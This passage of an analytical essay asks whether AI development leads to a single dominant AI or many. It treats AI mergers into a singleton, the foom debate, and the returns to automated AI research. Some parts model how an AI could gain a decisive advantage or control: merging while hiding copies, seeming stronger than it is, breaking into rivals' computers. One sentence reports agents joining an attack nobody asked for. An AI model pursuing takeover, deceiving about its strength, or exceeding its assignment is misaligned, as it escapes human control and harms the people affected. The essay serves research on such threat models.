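The weight w is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher w means that the new AI gives more priority to the first AI's goals. The case for this formula comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Critch and Russell explain and extend in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one side without being worse for the other. Harsanyi's theorem implies that, if both sides have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum. Two AIs that shared those beliefs and wanted a Pareto-optimal policy would therefore have good reason to use a weighted sum.

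The theorem doesn't determine w, so the AIs have to bargain over it. Suppose A and B want to divide 100 units of computing power, and each values its share at the logarithm of its size, so that doubling a share is always worth the same amount. The weighted sum is then highest when A's goals get a fraction w of the units. Suppose also that a fight would leave A with 60 units and B with 20, and destroy the rest. Both would then prefer any w between 0.6 and 0.8 to a fight.

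The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here that gives A about 70.5 units and B about 29.5, so w is about 0.705. A gets the higher weight because it would do better in a fight. A merger between a strong AI and a weak one would mainly serve the strong one's goals, and each AI would benefit from seeming stronger than it was.

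### What each side must verify

Bargaining of this kind requires each AI to know how strong the other is and what it wants. If B could pretend that it would get 30 units in a fight, it could demand a higher weight. Today's AIs are neural networks that don't store their goals as a readable formula, and nobody can reliably read those goals from the network's parameters. Future AIs might have goals that are easier to inspect, which would make it easier for them to merge.

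The AIs also have to make sure that neither side breaks the deal. Suppose A would win a war 80% of the time, and the two agree to save the cost of fighting by drawing lots with the same odds. If B wins the draw, A still has an 80% chance of winning a war, so it may attack anyway. B would then have to win both the draw and the war to survive, so its overall chance of surviving would fall from 20% to 4%.

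A merger could solve this if neither original AI kept the power to attack. The two could build the new AI on computers that both monitored, check its design together, and hand over their resources in small steps, so that neither risked much at once. Then both originals would shut down. But each would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a copy of itself or kept resources back. That could be harder than checking on a human partner, because an AI can copy itself to any suitable computer.

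### When the two sides hold different beliefs

Critch and Russell show that a fixed weight isn't the best choice if the two sides disagree about the facts. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake in half gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet even though neither cares about the colour.

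To carry out such bets, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, and she gets the whole cake whenever she has more than two-thirds.

The same rule could make a merged AI very one-sided. After three surprises like this, all in Alice's favour, her weight would be 729 times Bob's. An AI that began as an equal compromise might then in practice pursue only one side's goals, which the other side would have agreed to in advance. The effect depends on the two sides still disagreeing after each learns what the other believes, which Critch and Russell call a critical assumption. AIs that could share all their evidence might have less to bet on.

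### What kind of single AI results

If the merger worked, the new AI would be one decision-maker, and if every powerful AI joined, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Unlike an AI that had eliminated its rivals, it would still serve several sets of goals. If some of the original AIs faithfully served people, the new AI would still give weight to those people's interests. People whose interests no AI represented would get nothing from the merger, unless one of the AIs happened to care about them.

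An AI formed by merging several others might be hard to tell apart from one that had several values from the start. *A fungibility theorem* uses related mathematics to argue that even a single agent with several values should maximise a weighted sum of them.

A positive weight also doesn't guarantee a share of the resources. Suppose A gets three units of what it values from every unit of computing power and B gets one, with no diminishing returns. With equal weights, the merged AI would devote all its computing power to A's goal. B would foresee this and might insist on a guaranteed minimum, or on drawing lots to decide which goal the new AI adopts.

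AIs that belong to companies or governments would also need their owners' permission to merge. An owner who can retrain an AI or shut it down can also cancel its promises, so another AI would have little reason to trust them. The owners could agree to the merger themselves, but they would then give up control of their AIs to a system that also served their competitors.

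## The view that many AIs persist

People who expect many AIs to persist often agree that AI will become enormously capable, but they doubt that one project will get there far enough ahead to make the others irrelevant.

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had the best-known argument about this in 2008, on a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints it with a live debate from 2011 and some later essays. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden rise by self-improvement. Yudkowsky's definition, quoted in the retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, requires the rise to be local and to take weeks or hours, not years or decades. Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking and that the economy might then grow much faster, but he disputed that the rise would be local. According to a summary in the book, he put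 the chance of one hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and Yudkowsky at over 10%.

### Many small innovations

Hanson starts from research on innovation, which he reads as showing that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that even the big ones need many small ones to be useful.

Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If a small group with self-improving tools could outpace everyone else, this team should have had a decent chance. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that even a preview of modern software would have changed much, because building good tools also takes thousands of small insights from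 a large community of builders and users.

He thinks an AI's ability would come mostly from what he calls content, meaning the knowledge, routines and strategies it has picked up, and much less from its architecture, or general design. He compares this to building a better-planned New York in the desert. Few people would move there, even with better-placed roads, because most of what makes a city useful is the people already in it and what they do.

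A toy calculation shows why this favours plurality. Suppose 1,000 equally good teams each find one improvement a month, and all but one of them publish. The secretive team can use 1,000 improvements a month and everyone else can use 999. The secretive team therefore gains almost nothing, because a team's private advantage can't be larger than its own share of the progress.

Hanson also draws on history, counting three jumps in the world's growth rate, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over territory, and the other half from their neighbours copying them and intermarrying. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but the places that industrialised first needed one another's goods, and others could copy them. The gains went to a wider group each time, which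 Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily. Three cases are very weak evidence of a trend, but his explanation is more useful because we can check whether information leaks between AI developers.

In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) put the chance of a fuller version of the scenario, in which the AI's goals also change radically, at much less than 1%. Three of his reasons bear on whether one project could pull ahead. Very uneven technical advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three together would be 0.1%. But they may not be independent. A method for automating AI research would be broadly useful almost by definition, and a laboratory that had it would need fewer people who could leak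 it. If the first event has a 10% chance and each of the others then has a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 2.5%, which is 25 times as high.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools helped the team but left its members with the same brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the thing doing the designing. Hanson had listed factors that affect how large a lead the winner of a technological race gains, such as leaks, shared standards and the number of competitors. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The two mostly agreed on which factors matter but disagreed about how much weight to give recursivity.

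Yudkowsky's main evidence that architecture matters is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two have almost the same brain areas, though some are larger in humans, and about five million years of separate evolution left little time for new machinery to develop. Yet chimpanzees don't outperform humans in any branch of science by knowing more relevant facts. Hanson answered that language let humans pass on what they learned, and that the resulting accumulation of culture explains their success without any big architectural advantage. Late adopters of farming and industry shared in the gains by copying others, but chimpanzees couldn't copy humans well enough to do the same.

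Hanson's answer seems reasonable, but it implies that a fairly modest change was enough for one species to take over, provided the others couldn't copy it.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. AI projects wrote their own code and seldom imported one another's knowledge, so they looked to him more like separate species than firms in an economy. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a wide variety of forms and then converge on a standard, after which developers who start from scratch alone rarely beat groups that share improvements.

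Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about speed. Hanson took the scenario to mean about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said this misread him. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of between 100-fold and a million-fold before it had advanced nanotechnology, and further improvement after that. He added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible halfway through, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for that long would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

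Secrecy isn't enough for the two-year version, though. If capability grew 100-fold over two years at a steady pace, a rival four months behind would have less than half the leader's capability. If it grew a million-fold, the rival would have a tenth. These advantages are real, but far smaller than in the one-week version. A two-year foom needs either a much longer lead or growth that speeds up sharply towards the end.

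Finally, Yudkowsky rejects Hanson's choice of precedents. He would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and in both the newcomer took nearly everything. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* criticises the method of reasoning from past cases, arguing that they can correct a known bias, such as people's tendency to think that their own projects will finish early, but that an old trend need not hold for a new kind of event. Hanson replies in the book that he offers the trend only as a weak starting estimate, and that he trusts concepts that economists have tested on real growth more than ones invented for a single argument.

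### Services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether superintelligence has to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a world of "comprehensive AI services". One system translates, another designs engines and a third looks for flaws in software. Each does a bounded task with limited time and computing power. Together they can do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services.

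Recursive self-improvement still happens in this model, but through the research process. One system proposes a training method, others test it, and engineers use the result to build better versions of all of them. No system rewrites itself or needs a plan for the world. Drexler thinks AI development already works much like this, because customers pay for particular jobs and developers want systems whose behaviour they can check.

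He allows that someone may build an agent with broad goals, but argues that it would arrive late, in a world whose people already had superhuman help with computer security, weapons and planning. It would therefore have no monopoly on superintelligence. This is quite a good answer to the worry about the first superintelligent agent, as long as people had used the services to prepare.

Drexler's model gives less reason to think that power would stay divided. If one company or government owned the best services, including the research services that improve them, it could get far ahead without owning anything that looks like an agent. The leader would then be a human organisation, and the question would again be how quickly others could catch up. Agents could also outcompete services, because a customer with a month-long job might not want to break it into a hundred bounded tasks and check each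 one.

### A slightly weaker system comes first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano took Hanson's side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, with an argument that depends less on history. For most things people try to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful, so if many people are trying, someone will make the worse version first. Before there is an AI that could take over a world like ours, there should be a slightly weaker one that can't. People would already be using the weaker AI for research, business and defence, so the stronger one would arrive in a world that the weaker one had changed.

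According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against about 3% today. A sudden takeover by an obscure project would skip the four-year doubling. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

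Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021. Christiano uses one of its headings, "Slower takeoff means faster progress", to mean that a gradual takeoff could bring large changes sooner. Weaker AIs would already be transforming the economy at a point when, on Yudkowsky's view, not much would have happened yet.

Yudkowsky accepts that the inputs may improve smoothly, but he expects self-improvement to become explosive past some threshold. He is most confident that this would happen with an AI well above John von Neumann's level, and less sure how far below that level it could start. Similarly, in a nuclear pile, a tiny rise in the multiplication factor past 1 turns a dying reaction into a growing one. A slightly weaker system may therefore be almost as good in most uses and still be unable to improve itself explosively.

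Even if Christiano is right about the order of events, a project's lead in capability can grow later. When capability doubles every four years, a project four months ahead is only 6% more capable than its follower. If the doubling time falls smoothly to two weeks, the same four months makes it roughly 400 times as capable. Continuous progress gives everyone warning and decent tools, but the last stage can still be fast.

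### What an aspiring singleton would need

Recent versions of the case for many AIs start with the conditions under which one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A newly built AI would need strong returns to self-improvement, a doubling time much shorter than its lead, and a way to turn capability into control before its rivals go through the same process.

The second condition is the easiest to put into numbers. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's, if both grow exponentially at the same rate.

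| Lead | Doubling every 2 weeks | Every month | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | about 400 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 year | about 70 million | about 4,100 | 8 |

A close race therefore hurts an AI's chances of becoming a singleton, even when growth is fast. If a singleton would be a disaster, a runner-up with no hope of winning still does some good by staying close, because it shortens the time the leader has to act. Defences against a dangerous AI would also stop a well-meaning one from shutting down its dangerous competitors.

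Doubling every two weeks looks hard with today's methods. Training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader four months ahead can finish at most one new generation before its rival reaches the point where the leader started. To match that rate of doubling, the new generation would have to be about 400 times as capable as the last. In Yudkowsky's early scenarios, progress was much faster because the AI thought at the speed of a computer chip, taking billions of steps a second. Present models produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and each token takes an enormous number of chip operations.

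The returns also look weak, since performance rises slowly with computing power, and steady progress in algorithms may have depended on the field's rapid growth. Waiting for new chips and power stations would slow the process further. Levelling off would make a decisive advantage harder to get, though the leader could still get one if it levelled off high enough.

An AI would probably need more than a few months to gain control by winning elections or earning enough money to buy up the world's chips. The success of faster routes, such as breaking into rivals' computers, depends on how good the defenders are.

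I think the training-time argument is the weakest of these, because it assumes that AIs will improve the way AI companies improve them now. An AI might learn new skills while it works, as people do, without anyone training a new model from scratch. Much of what a system can do also depends on the ordinary software around the model, such as its tools and memory, and programmers can change that in hours. Nobody knows how much such changes could improve a system. People's attempts to become better thinkers in general have had disappointing results, which is some reason to expect limits, but people can't edit their own brains.

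### Research inside one laboratory

Defenders of a singleton now have a better reply to Hanson than the basement scenario. The large community of innovators that he thinks progress requires could consist of AIs inside one laboratory. In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses its best systems for its own research, and they get further ahead of the systems the public can buy. The scenario doesn't depend on one brilliant idea, because the company's AIs can find the thousands of small insights.

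If the secretive team among the 1,000 automates its research and finds 4,000 improvements a month, it can use 4,999 a month, including the 999 that the others publish, while every other team still has 999. Hanson's premise about small innovations is still true, but his conclusion no longer follows, because one team now makes most of the innovations.

The leader's advantage grows only until a second team also automates its research. If that happens four months later, the leader has 16,000 improvements that the second team lacks, and from then on both find new ones at the same rate. The gap could be smaller, because a hundred thousand AI researchers would often duplicate each other's findings and would compete for chips to run experiments. Employees and spies could also pass some of the results to other teams. The gap could also widen if each month's improvements made the next month's research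 faster. Hanson's argument works well against a small team with a clever design, but less well against a large laboratory that has automated its own staff's work before anyone else.

### Possible or likely

Wu takes a more general approach and goes through four arguments for a single dominant AI, finding a gap in each:

- A superintelligence with a decisive advantage would use it to take control. Wu replies that an AI with several goals might not want to, and that it might never get the advantage.
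- An AI has none of the internal conflicts of a human organisation, so the first one could improve quickly and disable its competitors. But the takeoff may be slow, a system slightly below superintelligence may be able to resist, and the leader may not know about every rival.
- AIs don't betray their owners' secrets, and rivals who do learn them need time to switch methods. But rivals can make progress independently, and the leader may hit a bottleneck while they catch up.
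- A scientific breakthrough could decide the matter. But others have much of the same background knowledge, and a discovery takes time to become a weapon. Chemists in Germany split the uranium atom in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945.

Wu argues that a rival needs only enough technology to avoid being conquered, which usually takes less time to develop than the technology to conquer everyone else.

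These replies show that none of the arguments is conclusive, and Wu claims only that competition between many AIs is a "nonnegligible possibility", which is much weaker than calling it likely. If the last three arguments describe independent routes to a decisive advantage, and each has only a 40% chance of working, there is a 78% chance that at least one works. If the winner would then use its advantage nine times out of ten, the chance that one AI ends up in control is about 71%, even though each route on its own will probably fail.

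Wu's positive reasons for expecting many AIs are weaker. The first is that AI uses a lot of energy. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, needed about 164,000 watts, compared with 20 for a human player. But its successor, AlphaGo Zero, ran on a single machine the following year and played better. The second is that a small team might be able to build an advanced AI in secret, so many would appear. This conflicts with the first reason, because if advanced AI needs huge amounts of power, few people can run one secretly. The third is that selection might give different AIs similar abilities and a similar drive to survive, producing a stalemate. That is possible, but similar abilities don't help a project that reaches them after someone else has taken control.

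### The AI industry in 2026

Neither side of the 2008 debate described today's AI very well. Yudkowsky said he was "emphatically" not using neural networks, and he expected a few deep insights to matter more than scale. He has since acknowledged that neural networks improved and generalised much faster and earlier than his view had implied. Hanson thought human-level AI might come first from copying human brains into computers, and he had hopes for Cyc, a project in which people entered facts into a computer by hand. He called the idea of reaching human-level AI by giving raw data to the right architecture "pure fantasy", but developers now train frontier models in a fairly similar way.

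Hanson did better on the points that bear on the number of AIs. Progress has come largely from bigger computers, more data and many improvements to known methods, and the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, the inherited content he said they would need. No unknown team in a basement has come close to the frontier. Designs have converged, as Hanson predicted, so the barrier that Yudkowsky expected between different AIs' concepts is much lower. A developer can even start from someone else's open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download). Christiano's view also fits the evidence so far, since each frontier model has followed a slightly weaker one that many people were already using. His forecast about world output remains untested, because growth is far below 19% a year.

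The industry fits Hanson's picture of an economy-wide effort less well. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his scenario from *The Age of Em*, in which the AI and its small team start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". The leading developers now spend billions of dollars and control a large part of the world's AI chips, so one of them would need to grow much less to dominate. Only a few organisations can afford to compete at the frontier. If many AIs do persist, they may look more like a handful of powerful systems watching one another than a market with thousands of suppliers.

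Drexler's model is partly right, since companies sell AI as a service and many systems do narrow jobs. But a single general model often does translation, programming and engineering, and developers increasingly give such models long tasks to do on their own. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident had a bounded assignment, but many of them still joined an attack that nobody had asked for.

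## Whether AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough

A laboratory that automates its research will keep speeding up only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Better AI can do more research, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Economists compare these two effects using a number called the return to research. If it is above 1, progress can accelerate without extra people or chips.

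### The return to research

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it for the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, also apply it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, so doubling A means getting the same result from half the computing power. The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of A. I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ (theta) sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how much more research input speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as A rises. The return to research, r, is λ/β. If research input keeps doubling at a steady pace, then in the long run efficiency doubles r times for every doubling of input.

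If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes θ × A^(λ − β), which is the earlier growth equation with e equal to λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β or, equivalently, if r is above 1.

A return above 1 can still mean slow acceleration. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts with software efficiency growing at 70% a year and sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, so r is 1.25. With those values, if AIs took over all the research, software efficiency would be growing only 1.7 times as fast once it had risen a thousandfold, and the blow-up date would be about 18 years away. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, r is still 1.25, but the blow-up date is only seven years away.

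Those figures assume that the AIs at first do no more research than people did. If automation instead multiplied research effort by 100 overnight, the 18 years would shrink to about three, and the seven years to less than a month. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ and the size of the initial jump in research effort matter at least as much for whether a leader could get far ahead within a few months.

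### Estimates from past research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input. American productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15%, which gives about 0.27. A more careful statistical fit by Erdil and colleagues gives about 0.25. If software had a return that low, AI research would slow down.

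Returns in software seem to be higher. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and his colleagues that found returns of around 1.25 in several areas, including computer vision and computer chess. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied similar evidence in a 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, both studies imply that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself while the number of human researchers stays fixed. Any acceleration would have to come from AI doing more of the research.

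I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between 1.25 and 1. Research input and productivity rose together so steadily in the American data that 67 years of data provide about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out that their measure of research input had no effect on productivity.

The estimate of r also depends on whom we count as a researcher. Suppose software efficiency triples every year. If the number of people working on the leading models also triples, r is 1. If we instead count everyone in the wider field, and that number grows by 50% a year, r is 2.7. If we count only researchers, we also leave out the extra computing power they had for experiments, and so attribute to them the progress that came from it.

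### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model extended the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

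Thorstad expects AI research to slow because good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and only a huge increase in research spending sustained Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AIs wouldn't remove it.

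But the chip example implies a return of about 5, well above 1. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings. If research productivity fell 18-fold while progress stayed steady, research effort must have risen 18-fold, which is about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives the return of about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, so β was above zero, but λ was far larger than β. If chips could have designed their successors, and nothing else had held them back, progress would have accelerated.

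Growth could also be very fast without feeding on itself. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham imagines human-equivalent AIs whose number doubles every year because companies keep buying chips. Research labour would then grow 100% a year instead of 5%, and in Jones's model productivity would also grow 20 times as fast, even at the low return found for the American economy.

Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is more convincing. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by arguing that a modest difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence isn't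 the same as skill at designing machines.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to Bostrom, who described the speed of an intelligence explosion as the effort applied to improving AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom gave examples of easy gains, such as training an AI on a whole library instead of a small database. Thorstad accepts that such gains exist, but sees no reason to expect them to continue until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people.

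Thorstad's argument counts heavily against godlike machines, but much less against a short burst of progress, which may be enough for one AI to dominate. He allows that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. A few doublings during its lead could put a leader well ahead, even if progress then slowed.

### Scarce computing power

Even brilliant AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and experiments need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its products.

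Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the number of chips available for experiments. A hundred times as many AI researchers with the same chips would then do only ten times as much research. An r of 1.25 would fall to about 0.63, and progress would slow down. The additional researchers would achieve nothing if each needed a fixed number of chips, but the shortage of chips would hardly matter if clever researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

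Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined how AI companies responded when the price of researchers changed relative to the price of chips. They were trying to find out which case is closest to reality, but their findings were inconclusive. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for a given kind of experiment, which helps the feedback loop continue. But as the leading models get larger, useful experiments may have to get larger too.

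Some improvements may also work only on a large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms raised training efficiency by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and his co-authors illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing power. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the chips stopped coming, researchers might look for other methods.

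AI may also be good at improving only some parts of a system. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's computing power to a thousandth would not quite double overall efficiency, and improving it further would add almost nothing. The resulting burst of growth would be temporary, but it could look like the start of an explosion for several months, which might be long enough for a leader to take advantage of it.

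Money could relieve the shortage of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. The strengths of the loops add up, so a research loop with a strength of 0.7 and an economic loop with a strength of 0.4 would each die out alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 exceeds the threshold of 1. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors, and growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years, which is fast for an economy but slow compared with a lead of a few months.

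### Capability has no natural unit

Nobody can check directly whether AI capability is accelerating, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an AI's test score rises by one point each year.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Falls |
| 2^x | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Stays the same |
| 2^(x²) | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 | Rises |

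All three scales rank the systems in the same order, so a test that shows only which system is better gives no reason to prefer one scale over another.

Thorstad cites the slow rise of chess ratings with computing power, which Yudkowsky also noted, as a reason for doubt. But in Erdil and colleagues' conversion for the chess program Stockfish, a gain of about 100 rating points is equivalent to a doubling of software efficiency. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating therefore grows by a smaller percentage each year, while its efficiency grows exponentially, roughly doubling every year.

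Efficiency is a safer measure than a score because it has a unit, the computing power needed for a fixed result. A lead measured in time doesn't depend on the scoring scale either. If a rival reaches the leader's score four months later, it is four months behind however we scale the scores.

Nathan Langley, whose theorems about competition for resources appeared earlier, also looked for acceleration in data. In his fits, positive curvature means that growth is speeding up and negative curvature means that it is slowing down. He found a curvature of +0.005 for the computing power used to train frontier models from 2012 to 2026, with an interval that includes zero. None of the benchmarks he fitted shows acceleration either. He calls the curvature of two benchmarks significantly negative, but the interval for one of them, the programming test SWE-bench Verified, just includes zero.

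Training computing power mostly reflects company spending, so its steady growth doesn't show whether AI is making research more productive. Benchmark scores are also limited as a measure because they have to flatten as they approach 100%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified may flatten even sooner because some of its tests reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had this fault.

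Langley's data also end in May 2026. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected the problem set between those dates, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but the corrections alone can't explain such a large rise. Still, one jump on one test is weak evidence that AI progress as a whole is accelerating.

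### Trends up to autumn 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, a rate of about 16 points a year.

Ordinary growth in inputs seems sufficient to explain that slope. Figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply that each doubling of effective computing power (chips multiplied by software efficiency) adds about 4.5 points to the index. If training computing power grows four- or fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the observed rise. But these growth rates come mostly from data up to 2024, so errors in the estimates could hide a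 moderate contribution from AI researchers.

Progress sped up in 2024, when the best score on Epoch's index started rising about 90% faster than before. AI-written code can't explain much of that. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company adopted before February 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. If AI labour were already speeding up progress strongly, we might expect the best score to have started rising faster again after that change, but it hasn't yet.

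A speed-up could still come. In a note on how much AI agents contribute to research, METR (2026) calls capability trends a lagging indicator, because they show a speed-up only after a laboratory has finished a better model. The agents' contribution is also hard to separate from those of people and chips.

METR's own time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a skilled person would need to do a task. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at around four months.

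METR's test can no longer reliably measure the best models. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. So we can't use the measure that showed the clearest acceleration to determine whether it has continued during the months in which AI took over much of the laboratories' programming.

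### How much research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Despite this increase, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

The two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. The speed-up could grow quickly later, since research would go ten times as fast if AI did 90% of the work instantly.

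OpenAI has also greatly increased its use of AI for research. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At the August rate, that would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure research output.

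A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives a more direct test. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and that METR estimated each further 1% took people about 16 hours, most of them spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, but their contributions were small.

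*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot clears those branches quickly, and then progress depends on people again. If AI research agents work this way, each new model would bring a laboratory a burst of improvements rather than an explosion. But a new model might also reach higher branches, and if each burst helped to build the next model, the bursts could follow one another without a pause.

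### An estimate of the loop's strength

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors tried to combine this evidence in the September 2026 version of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples;
- the effect of better algorithms on capability, which is about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency;
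- the effect of one more index point on research productivity, which is the least certain of the three.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1, which requires one extra index point to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's researchers at least 15% more productive.

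The observed figure seems lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of early 2025, when AI gave little or no measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The paper concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

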